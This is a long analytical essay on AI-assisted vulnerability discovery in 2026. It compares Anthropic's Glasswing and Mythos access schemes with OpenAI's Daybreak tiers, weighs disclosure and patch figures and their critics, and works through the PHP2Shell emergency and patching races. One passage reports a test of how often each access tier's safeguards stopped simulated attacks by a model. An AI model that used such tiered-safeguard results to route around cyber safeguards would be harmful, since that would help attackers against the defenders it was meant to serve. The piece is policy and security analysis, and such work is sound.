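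Finally, repairs to a small number of programs have to protect a large number of people. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is the best reason to start with a short list, since one repair to the Linux kernel helps everyone who installs the update. But most organizations also depend on software that would never make the list, such as the billing program with its few thousand installations, where a thief can read customers' invoices even if the operating system is secure.

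A short list also gives the developer much power over who is protected. According to Axios, organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic can judge how many people depend on a company's software, but lobbying favors organizations that already know whom to contact.

### The case for wide access in tiers

OpenAI expects attackers to get strong models soon, whatever any one developer does. Anthropic predicts nearly the same, so the two disagree mainly about what to do in the meantime. Someone who accepts the prediction can still object to wide access, because if attackers would otherwise get such a model in a year, a stolen account today gives them an extra year to do damage with it.

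OpenAI's case also depends on many more defenders being able to use the models well. Anthropic conceded in June that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The best objection comes from Jeff Williams, founder of the security foundation OWASP. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Expands Mythos Access to 150 More Organizations*, he said that most organizations "still remediate at human speed," so finding more flaws doesn't make their software safer. Wide access could even make matters worse for open-source maintainers if hundreds of teams scanned the same library and reported the same flaw.

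The objection is weaker when a company scans its own code, because the people who receive the report can also change the code. In Claude Security's first three weeks, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic's open-source reports led to far fewer patches over a longer period, and Anthropic attributed the difference largely to volunteers and the disclosure process. This is good evidence for giving companies wide access to tools for their own repositories, but it doesn't show that they also need a model that writes exploits.

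Wide access also depends on the developer's ability to tell defenders from attackers. Identity checks catch some impostors, but the number of mistakes grows with the number of customers. Suppose one approved organization in a thousand is dishonest or has let a thief into its account. A list of 50 would probably contain none, a list of 2,000 about two, and a list of 200,000 about 200. OpenAI acknowledged in August that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from the models' own behavior, but it considered wide access for defenders important enough to accept those risks.

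OpenAI addresses this problem with tiers that give most customers only the less dangerous abilities. This works only if the lower tiers are still useful. They probably are for a hospital that wants to review its code or examine a suspicious file. They are much less useful to an independent researcher who needs to show that two flaws can be combined into a break-in, because the middle tier refuses nearly all such requests.

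### What Glasswing found

Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. This is the easiest of Glasswing's results to trust, because Mozilla itself judged the flaws to be real and fixed them. It is weaker evidence of how much the model had improved, because Anthropic didn't say how long Mozilla searched or how much computation it used each time.

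In the program's first weeks, the partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Most partners found hundreds, and several told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the model's false-positive rate better than human testers'. Outsiders can't check most of this, because the partners searched private code and Anthropic published only the total.

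Anthropic gave more detail about its own search of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview found 23,019 possible flaws there and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, examined 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

Maintainers also tended to rate flaws as less severe than Claude did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at the published findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. A team that fixed flaws in the order Claude suggested would therefore spend a lot of its time on minor ones.

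Anthropic published much larger totals in October. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans had found 5,500 more by October. Over 33,000 of them were high or critical. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* (2026) reports that the partners' figures came from only 33 organizations and that over 9,300 patches had been released. That is about 7 patches for every 100 flaws, though one patch can repair several flaws. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. That estimate depends heavily on assumptions about partners that didn't answer the survey, and the partners with the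 most to show may have been the most likely to reply.

### The disclosure record

Anthropic keeps a public dashboard of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a mailing list of security engineers, Coopersmith (2026) pointed out that "disclosed" on the dashboard means Anthropic has told the maintainers. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them. By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and counted 629 as patched (Anthropic, 2026).

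The patched share doubled from 6% to 12%, partly because Anthropic had just removed many duplicates from the number disclosed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had found that many of its reports described flaws it had already reported.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most reports were still within the 90-day period, some maintainers fixed flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. Several maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. The 90-day period for the May reports had ended by November, but Anthropic hasn't published what share of them it knows to be patched.

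The dashboard also shows that Claude models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and that the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had reached maintainers. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic says that it and the firms lacked the capacity to report many others.

Anthropic sent the other 3,225 reports to maintainers without outside review, often because the maintainers had asked for everything. The 94.2% rate doesn't cover these reports, which make up almost two-thirds of those disclosed.

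### Schneier's criticism

The security writer Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" two months after its launch. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) objected that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, that Anthropic was asking the public to trust figures without the details behind them, and that Mythos was no better than other models at finding vulnerabilities.

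Schneier was right about the patches, although most of the reports were only weeks old when he wrote. He gave no evidence for his claim about other models. The published comparisons don't settle it either, because they mostly measure how well models exploit known flaws.

His complaint about secrecy is harder to answer, since publishing the details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic's partial solution is a public ledger. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a string of characters computed from the full report. Nobody can work out the report from the hash, but changing a single word of the report would produce a different hash. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can compute its hash and check it against the ledger. A match proves that Anthropic had written this exact report by the time it published the hash, but not that the flaw is real.

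### Why VulnCheck counts fewer fixes

The most detailed criticism comes from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. In April, VulnCheck found only one CVE explicitly credited to Glasswing. By November, it had traced 442 to Anthropic, about 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reported that Anthropic had marked 217 of its 37,966 findings as fixed.

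KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's figures with Anthropic's, found that VulnCheck quoted the individual numbers correctly but based part of its criticism on an interpretation they don't support. VulnCheck counts ledger entries with the status "fixed," while Anthropic's dashboard counts every reported flaw for which the maintainers have since released a patch, whether or not they answered the report.

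| Date in 2026 | Patched, according to the dashboard | Marked "fixed" in the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | 97 | 27 |
| Early September | 421 | 202 |
| 2 November | 629 | 217 |

The gap most likely exists because Anthropic waits to reveal a finding until the disclosure period ends, usually about 45 days after the patch, so that users can update. Garrity, of VulnCheck, could match the 202 fixed entries in September to projects, which suggests that Anthropic marks an entry as fixed only when it names the software. If so, a flaw patched in October would be on the dashboard but not among the ledger's fixes.

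The delay can't explain the whole gap, though. The 45 days would have ended before November for the 421 flaws patched by early September, yet the ledger still listed only 217 fixes. Anthropic may have extended some periods or fallen behind in updating the ledger. The better figure for how many patches exist is 629, but outsiders can't yet check most of them.

VulnCheck's comparison with the 37,966 candidates also makes the program look worse than it was. Most of those candidates had never reached a maintainer, so nobody outside Anthropic could have fixed them. Maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws that Anthropic had reported.

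In the ledger, a duplicate is a finding that repeats another of Anthropic's own. VulnCheck also misread the jump in duplicates, from 2 in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. VulnCheck has better evidence for that point from September, when it found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. The duplicates are still a fair criticism of Anthropic, because some maintainers had to read about the same bug twice.

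VulnCheck's best evidence about that burden comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours checking five "confirmed" findings from Mythos, of which only one was a vulnerability, and a minor one. Of a later batch of 34 published reports from Anthropic, the project rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to assess nine. About a quarter of the assessed reports were therefore right, far below Anthropic's 94.2%. Curl has been searched for flaws more thoroughly than most programs, so reports on other projects may be more accurate. Still, curl's results show that Anthropic's average can be a poor guide to what a particular project will receive.

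VulnCheck reports that attackers have used two of the 442 flaws and concludes that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a successful program would also produce a low number. A flaw that defenders repair before attackers learn of it should never appear in an attack.

### Why the totals can't rank the programs

For Glasswing, Anthropic hasn't published counterparts to some of OpenAI's largest figures, such as the number of commits scanned and the 500,000 findings that Codex Security automatically determined to be fixed. But OpenAI hasn't published an outside review of Codex Security's findings like the one that covered 1,752 of Anthropic's.

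Even figures with similar names measure different things. Anthropic's partners reported "verified" vulnerabilities, but ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) notes that the partners sorted their findings differently. OpenAI's customers decide when to mark a finding as fixed. Totals also grow with the amount of code searched, and Glasswing began with some of the world's largest codebases.

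The two companies' efforts are most comparable in their open-source work. By November, maintainers had accepted patches equal to 23% of the issues in OpenAI's Patch the Planet and had patched 12% of the flaws that Anthropic reported. But Patch the Planet's engineers agree on the work with maintainers beforehand and write many of the patches themselves. That help may explain the higher percentage, which probably has little to do with whether GPT-5.5 or Mythos Preview is the better model. A fair test would use the same repositories and budget for both models, have the same maintainers judge the reports, and track each flaw until users had installed the fix.

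### How the programs became more alike

Anthropic began expanding Glasswing on 2 June by inviting about 150 more organizations from over 15 countries. Many of them provide power, water, health care or communications. Anthropic still decided whom to admit, and each organization had to meet the company's security requirements first.

In August, the two companies' approaches became more alike. OpenAI divided Daybreak into its Blue and Red tiers. A few days earlier, according to Axios, it had delayed its Astra model because of the model's hacking ability. OpenAI, which had criticized programs limited to a few approved partners, was now holding back a model for much the same reason as Anthropic.

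On 21 August, Anthropic moved to give customers a model's results without letting them prompt the model, as OpenAI was already doing with its security partners. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the company began working with security companies to build Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, into their products. It also let customers on its Enterprise plans scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Claude Security, and it set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security.

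In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) replaced the short list with three tiers. It merged Glasswing into an existing program for vetted security teams, and Glasswing's members moved to the top tier. By late November, the companies' schemes matched closely:

| Work | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing and patching one's own code | General models, without special vetting | General models, without special vetting |
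| Analyzing malware and confirming flaws | Daybreak Blue | Defense Access |
| Penetration testing and red teaming | Daybreak Red | Red Team Access |
| The most restricted access | Daybreak Red and separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber | Specialized Access, for testing systems such as power grids |

The top row omits a difference in strictness, since Anthropic says its general models block most security work. Anthropic also offers Mythos 5.1, a newer version of its strongest security model, in all three tiers and varies what the model blocks by tier, while OpenAI reserves its specialized security models for Red. A hospital in Anthropic's lowest tier can use the same model as a power company in the highest, but only for defensive tasks.

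Anthropic tested these blocks with Claude Opus 5.5 on ten simulated attacks, making five attempts at each. Without special access, the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they intervened in 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they stopped none, and the model completed 34, about the same success rate as without any safeguards. Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue both stop almost all offensive work, though the companies used different tests.

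Anthropic also involves the government more in its top tier, reviewing each applicant together with US officials. US export controls had already interrupted its customers' access to Mythos 5 for a time. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company later restored access for a set of US organizations.

Two days after announcing the tiers, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing hadn't yet reduced cyber risk enough, even though partners had found many vulnerabilities. It launched OSS Scanner, which gives open-source projects free, regular scans on request. The maintainers of the billing program, who had no realistic chance of joining Glasswing in April, could now request a scan from Anthropic or apply to either company for vetted access. With OSS Scanner, they would also have to work out for themselves which findings were real.

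## Do such tools favor defenders or attackers?

In its April action plan, OpenAI said it was confident that AI could shift the balance toward defense. A month later, Anthropic predicted that important code would become much harder to attack and hacking far less common. By then, models had found thousands of flaws. But the same finding can lead to a patch or a break-in, so we can't tell from the number of findings which side gains.

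### What would count as an advantage

The most direct measure is the number of successful attacks. The tools favor defenders if that number is lower than it would have been without them. Another measure is how long machines stay exposed, meaning that attackers have a working exploit and the owner hasn't installed the patch. Ten machines exposed for three days add up to 30 machine-days. A third measure compares what an attacker spends on a break-in with what defenders spend to prevent it.

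These measures can disagree. A flaw might lead to only a handful of break-ins because thousands of technicians worked through the night to install the patch. The problem would then look minor if we counted attacks but major if we counted costs. Each measure also requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

### The defenders' argument

The case that AI favors defenders needs three premises:

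- Defenders have a head start, because they hold the source code and get the strongest models first.
- Serious flaws can run out, because defenders remove them faster than programmers write new ones.
- Users install the fixes before attackers find the same flaws.

If all of this were true, attackers would have fewer flaws to use each year and little time to use them. But the argument fails if users install patches late, however quickly maintainers find and patch each flaw.

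### How much of a head start defenders have

A company that keeps its source code private has an advantage, since an attacker has to probe its programs from outside. The maintainers of the billing program have much less of an advantage, because anyone can download their code. They do know what the program is supposed to do, for example that staff may see every invoice and customers only their own, but an attacker could probably infer this from the other pages.

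OpenAI itself says the lead in models is temporary. In April, Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in about six months, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. AISI's measurements in July put the gap at four to seven months, close to his estimate.

The leading models still had some of their lead over open models in the autumn. The security company Hacktron asked several models to adapt a known exploit for the programming language PHP to a new target, as described in *PHP2Shell & October’s critical CVEs, two weeks on* (2026). The leading models did it in hours, while none of the open models tested succeeded. This task is harder than the bug-finding Stamos had in mind, so the result doesn't contradict him, and Hacktron expects the gap to narrow. The lead also doesn't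 protect against an attacker who gets into an approved account.

Eric Parizo, an analyst at Cernivera Research, thinks attackers will gain first even if defenders have equally good tools. He told TechTarget that something new and unproven almost always helps attackers early on because "defenders just perpetually have more on their plates." An attacker can start using a tool right away, while a company must first decide who may use it, which code it may send to an outside developer and who approves the patches.

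Parizo's argument is convincing for an ordinary company, and it is strongest when everyone gets a tool at once. It fits the largest software makers less well, because several of them had Mythos Preview months before attackers could have had anything similar. Mozilla used the time to fix 271 flaws in Firefox.

### Whether the flaws can run out

Stamos described two possible futures to Platformer. In the optimistic one, models are only slightly better than people at finding flaws, and there is "a huge but finite pool" to find and fix. In the pessimistic one, every new model reveals types of flaws that nobody had imagined. Researchers at Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence unit, lean toward the optimistic view. They expect the surge in discoveries to level off once AI has worked through old code (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*).

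Even in the optimistic future, the number of flaws wouldn't fall to zero. Suppose a large program has 1,000 serious flaws. Each year its developers fix half of the existing flaws and add 100 in new code. The total falls to 600 after one year, 400 after two and 300 after three. It eventually settles near 200, where the developers fix 100 flaws a year and add 100. If coding agents helped them write so much more code that they added 200 flaws a year, the total would settle near 400. Attackers would still have fewer than half as many flaws to exploit as at the start.

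The evidence so far is consistent with either defenders or attackers gaining the advantage. Google released 3,686 security fixes for Chrome's desktop versions between January and October 2026, compared with 270 in all of 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Is Finding Software Flaws Faster Than The World Can Fix Them* (2026). Those figures show how fast Google is removing flaws but not how many are left. PHP's developers repaired two critical flaws in October and another 18 flaws in November, seven of them critical, as Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports. PHP still had serious flaws, but the November ones all required unusual settings, so the easiest flaws to exploit may have become rarer. Stronger evidence that defenders are gaining would be the same model finding fewer and fewer serious flaws in each new release with the same search budget.

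The best argument for optimism is that developers could catch bugs before anyone installs the software. Anthropic expects them to catch most bugs at that stage. If an agent had caught the missing ownership check before release, no firm would have had a patch to install. This could make new software much safer, but it wouldn't fix copies already in use.

### The race to install a patch

For those copies, the outcome depends on whether the owner installs the patch before an attacker exploits the flaw. Invented numbers can illustrate how much a faster exploit matters.

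Suppose that after the maintainers release a patch, firms update half of the remaining unpatched machines every 14 days. Half are still open after 14 days and a quarter after 28. After *t* days, the share still open is 0.5 raised to the power *t*/14:

| Exploit ready after | Machines still open |
|---|---|
| 10 days | 61% |
| 1 day | 95% |
| 1 hour | 99.8% |

If an attacker has an exploit ready in an hour instead of the ten days it once took, almost none of the machines will have been patched, compared with the 39% that would have been patched after ten days.

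To bring the share back to 61%, firms would have to patch 240 times as fast, because the attacker now needs one hour instead of ten days. They would have to update half of the remaining machines every 84 minutes instead of every 14 days, which no organization that tests patches by hand could do.

This bleak picture for defenders assumes that the attacker strikes every machine as soon as the exploit is ready. If the attacker has to work through them slowly, the total time machines spend exposed matters more. In the example, the average machine stays unpatched for about 20 days. If the exploit takes ten days to develop, the average machine is exposed for about 12 days, counting those patched in time as zero. If it takes one hour, the average is the full 20. To get back to 12, firms would have to update half of the remaining machines about every eight and a half days, which many could manage.

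Defenders therefore have a much better chance against an exploit that attackers must adapt to each target than against one that works everywhere unchanged. They can also gain time by blocking the attack on the network.

### The PHP emergency

About 71% of websites use PHP. In October 2026, its developers fixed two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in.

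ABC Color's *Desarrollador PHP urge usar parches para corregir vulnerabilidades críticas en servidores* (2026) reports, citing the PHP Foundation, that a developer noticed signs of a memory problem in 2024. The security team feared releasing a bad fix and had many other duties, so the work stopped and started for months. In August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif showed that an attacker could use the problem to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day. The foundation used OpenAI's Daybreak Red and Anthropic's Mythos to check reports and exploits, but says that a person made every decision and worked on every patch.

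The patch came out on 21 October, 71 days after those reports on 11 August. That delay is a useful test of a claim by Himanshu Anand, the analyst who turned React's patches into an exploit in 30 minutes. According to The Hacker News, Anand wrote that the 90-day disclosure policy "is dead." He argued that the window protects nobody if ten strangers find the same bug within six weeks.

Two organizations reported the same cause on the same day, which supports his premise. But his conclusion goes too far, because other finders may also keep the secret. If each independent finder has a 5% chance of being a criminal, the chance that no criminal knows of the flaw is 95% with one finder and about 60% with ten. Secrecy protects much less than it did, but it still helps. If Calif had published its discovery in August, every affected server would have been exposed for 71 days with no patch to install.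 Anand's 30-minute exploit is a separate problem because it starts from a published patch, so keeping the flaw secret beforehand can't prevent it.

The PHP flaws stayed secret almost until the patch. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patch, and the company doesn't know how the attacker got the details, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). On 20 October, the flaws' CVE numbers began to circulate online, and Calif accidentally published a video of its exploit. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that tools named after the flaw were scanning websites ten hours before the official release. The senders of about a third of this early traffic described it as defensive, so it wasn't all preparation for attacks.

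Owners then patched quickly for two days before slowing down. According to the scanning company Censys, they upgraded about 4.3 million PHP services on 22 October and about as many on the 23rd. By the following Monday, the daily number had fallen to about 346,000 (IT-Administrator, *PHP2Shell*, 2026). After two weeks, about 29 million of 46 million servers (63%) were still vulnerable. After four weeks, more than half still were, according to Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). In the invented example, only a quarter would have been open by then. Censys relies on the version number a server reports, and some suppliers install a fix without changing that number, so the true shares were lower.

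Although so many servers were open, only a handful of break-ins had been confirmed about three weeks after the patch, despite millions of attempted attacks, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026). The security company Dream found one campaign that had taken over 24 firewalls and a management server in four countries. @IT's *PHPの重大欠陥「PHP2Shell」 4600万台中2900万台がいまだに脆弱* (2026) reports an explanation from Kaspersky, another security company, that the exploit depends on how each server is built and configured, so attackers have to adapt it. The attackers chose 240 targets from about 19,000 devices they had located.

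PHP was thus closer to the slow race than the fast one, and some experts now think people overestimated the danger. But Hacktron's test suggests that the leading models can cut the work of adapting the exploit to hours, so the difficulty that protected most servers may not last. The confirmed break-ins are also a minimum. Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part, But its Just the Start for* (2026), an opinion article, points out that one form of the attack could read passwords from a server's memory without planting any program that an investigator might find. Patching the server doesn't make those passwords secret again.

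The defense also disrupted services. Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organizations that couldn't patch to take their systems offline. As a precaution, London's Metropolitan Police and Dutch government services shut down sites, and parts of Wikipedia went offline. Australia's cyber agency closed the site that carried its advice.

Customers of Akamai, one of Daybreak's launch partners, had more time. According to *A Defense-in-Depth Response to PHP2Shell* (Chik, 2026), Akamai already had a rule to detect the attack when the flaws became public, and set it to block less than four hours later. Akamai sells this service, and the rule covers only traffic that passes through its network, but the example is still a good answer to the 84-minute calculation.

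### What the 2026 figures can show

Records of vulnerabilities give a broader view than one emergency. By 13 November 2026, VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs published that year. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, sets this beside a slightly lower count by the tracking site CVE.ICU, which also gives a total for 2025. Several catalogues list the flaws that attackers are known to have used:

| | 2025 | 2026 |
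|---|---|---|
| CVEs published, by CVE.ICU's count | 48,150 | 97,664 by 14 November |
| Flaws VulnCheck newly listed as exploited | 884 | 1,363 by mid-November |
| Flaws CISA confirmed as exploited | 245 | 283 by autumn |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days | 80 days in the first half |
| Share of exploited flaws attacked by the day of publication | 29% | 23% in the first half |

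VulnCheck says attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws and that this share has stayed stable, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). A stable share of twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited ones. VulnCheck listed nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of the year and more than 860 in the next four and a half months, so the monthly number more than doubled.

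Some of that increase could come from better detection, since VulnCheck automatically lists flaws that attackers use against its decoy servers. CISA's shorter catalogue grew more slowly. Talos found that additions to it rose 37% in a year when the number of published flaws rose 105%. Both catalogues still show attackers using more flaws than before.

Dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number of published ones is also risky. Zero Day Clock, a public site that tracks exploitation, doesn't calculate this share because the CVE Program has allowed more organizations to issue CVE numbers. The number of published flaws can therefore grow for administrative reasons, which lowers the exploited share without making anyone safer.

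The last row of the table is the best news for defenders. If attackers were using AI to find flaws first, they should be exploiting more of them before publication. Figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) work out to about 256 flaws exploited that early in 2025. The share for the first half of 2026 works out to fewer than 120, so the pace didn't rise. Garrity, of VulnCheck, concludes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) that, for now, leading models are more likely to help defenders strengthen software than help attackers find flaws first.

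The evidence up to June supports him, although it excludes undetected attacks, and many attacks come to light only months later. Once a flaw is public, though, attackers are moving faster, as the fall from 120 days to 80 shows. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing how quickly flaws are found and exploited.

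Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws whose finders had used AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same share as for other flaws. This is some evidence that publishing flaws found with AI doesn't give attackers an unusually useful list. The data don't cover flaws that criminals find with AI, because criminals don't report them to the CVE Program.

Microsoft's updates show how far ahead of attackers a large company can get. Before June, Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month. In September it published 975, and attackers had already exploited three of those flaws. In October it published 1,415, more than in any earlier full year, and attackers had exploited one. Microsoft and the researchers who report to it had found almost all of these flaws before any known attacker did. Each monthly update combines many fixes, so Windows users don't have to install 1,415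 separate patches. But the counts of exploited flaws don't include attacks after release, when attackers can study the fixes.

The catalogues list each exploited flaw once, whether it harmed one firm or a hundred thousand. These figures can therefore show that attackers are using more flaws, and using them sooner, but not whether the number of successful attacks has risen.

### Overloaded maintainers and security teams

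Finding more flaws helps defenders only if someone has time to deal with them. In March 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs bug-bounty programs, paused its Internet Bug Bounty, which covered widely used open-source software. According to The Hacker News, the company said AI-assisted researchers were finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them. The pause may have given maintainers some relief, but it also removed a reason to report a flaw instead of selling it. The curl project had closed its reward program in January, when AI-generated reports overwhelmed the team.

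The PHP Foundation's only full-time employee was its executive director, and most of its 14 contractors worked part-time, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* (2026). From July, the team published 15 CVEs and dealt with more than 100 invalid, duplicate or unreproducible reports, according to @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる” 事件の裏にあったエンジニアの根深い課題* (2026). AI tools added to this work, but they also reduced it by checking reports and grouping those with the same cause. The tools couldn't settle how to change the way PHP handles memory without breaking the software that depends on it, which was the question that had delayed the repair since 2024.

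The people who install patches face a similar surge. In October and November, the US vulnerability database added more than 17,000 flaws a month, about four times the 2025 average, according to IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026). Rushing to patch is also risky. When an internal network at the US National Security Agency failed for several days in November, patching prevented some of its systems from restarting.

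Most teams can't install every patch quickly, and they may not need to. In June, CISA dropped its fixed deadlines and told organizations to start with flaws that attackers already use and machines reachable from the internet. That is sensible if attackers exploit only one or two flaws in a hundred, but it is hard to know which ones they will exploit next.

Public exploits are a less helpful warning than they used to be. Peterson (2026), in *Death By 20,000 PoCs*, reports that VulnCheck had reviewed more than 17,800 supposed exploits and write-ups by mid-August, almost as many as in all of 2025. Fake exploits written by AI had become common, and GitHub entries were most often rejected because they contained no exploit code. Attackers who download these also waste time, but a security team has to check each one that appears to threaten its systems.

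### Large firms, hospitals and machines nobody updates

A large software company can do most of what the defenders' argument requires. It has private code, early access to strong models and staff to write patches, and it can send updates to its customers automatically. Many other organizations depend on someone else for at least one of these.

IPinfo measured how much this matters after the PHP emergency by following 87,865 websites that ran supported versions of PHP and didn't yet show the fix on 22 October. On five networks where the hosting company updates PHP for its customers, 95.6% showed the fix two days after its release. On the cloud services of Amazon, DigitalOcean, Oracle and Contabo, where each owner has to update the server, only 12.5% did. Two weeks after the release, the figures were 96.4% and 22.7%. IPinfo warns that these are minimums, especially for the cloud servers, because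 some fixes don't change the version number.

A small shop with a managed website was therefore probably safer than a much larger company that ran its own neglected server. An organization's size seems to matter less than whether someone is responsible for installing updates. Managed hosting is the most practical response to the 84-minute problem, since a hosting company can update thousands of sites without waiting for their owners to act. A better model for finding flaws won't help the owner of a neglected server, and may harm him by adding to the known ways to break in.

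Medical practices face this risk with OpenEMR, free patient-records software that serves an estimated 100,000 medical providers. More than 100 CVEs for it appeared in November 2026. VulnCheck published many of them and set up decoy copies of the software in seven countries. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that attackers began exploiting the new flaws within a day. They made 1,053 attacks in under three weeks, stealing database passwords and installing backdoors.

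The attacks show how little time a clinic would have had to update, and a small clinic may have no technician. Because the targets were decoys, we can't tell from the attacks how many real clinics lost data. None of the OpenEMR flaws was in CISA's catalogue, so an organization that followed only that list would have missed them.

Defenders can't patch some systems, however fast they work, because nobody makes patches for them. About 24 million of the PHP services that Censys could identify ran version 8.1 or older. The developers published no ready-made update for these versions, and no fix at all for the oldest ones. IPinfo found that only 2.8% of such sites moved to a fixed version within two weeks. According to NDTV, about one in five Android devices that browse the web in India runs a version that no longer gets critical security fixes from Google.

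The XWEB EVO, which controls supermarket refrigeration, has had no patches since March 2026. VulnCheck published 14 flaws in it, and the first attempt to exploit one reached a decoy 1 hour and 40 minutes after they appeared in the US vulnerability database. Saboteurs had broken into equipment at about 700 French supermarkets, including controllers of the same family. France attributes that attack to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

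Owners of such equipment can still take it off the internet, and many do once they have a strong enough reason. After the October sabotage, the number of refrigeration dashboards from another maker, Danfoss, reachable online in France fell from 1,324 to 131 within about a month. The number barely changed when researchers published six new flaws in Danfoss controllers in November.
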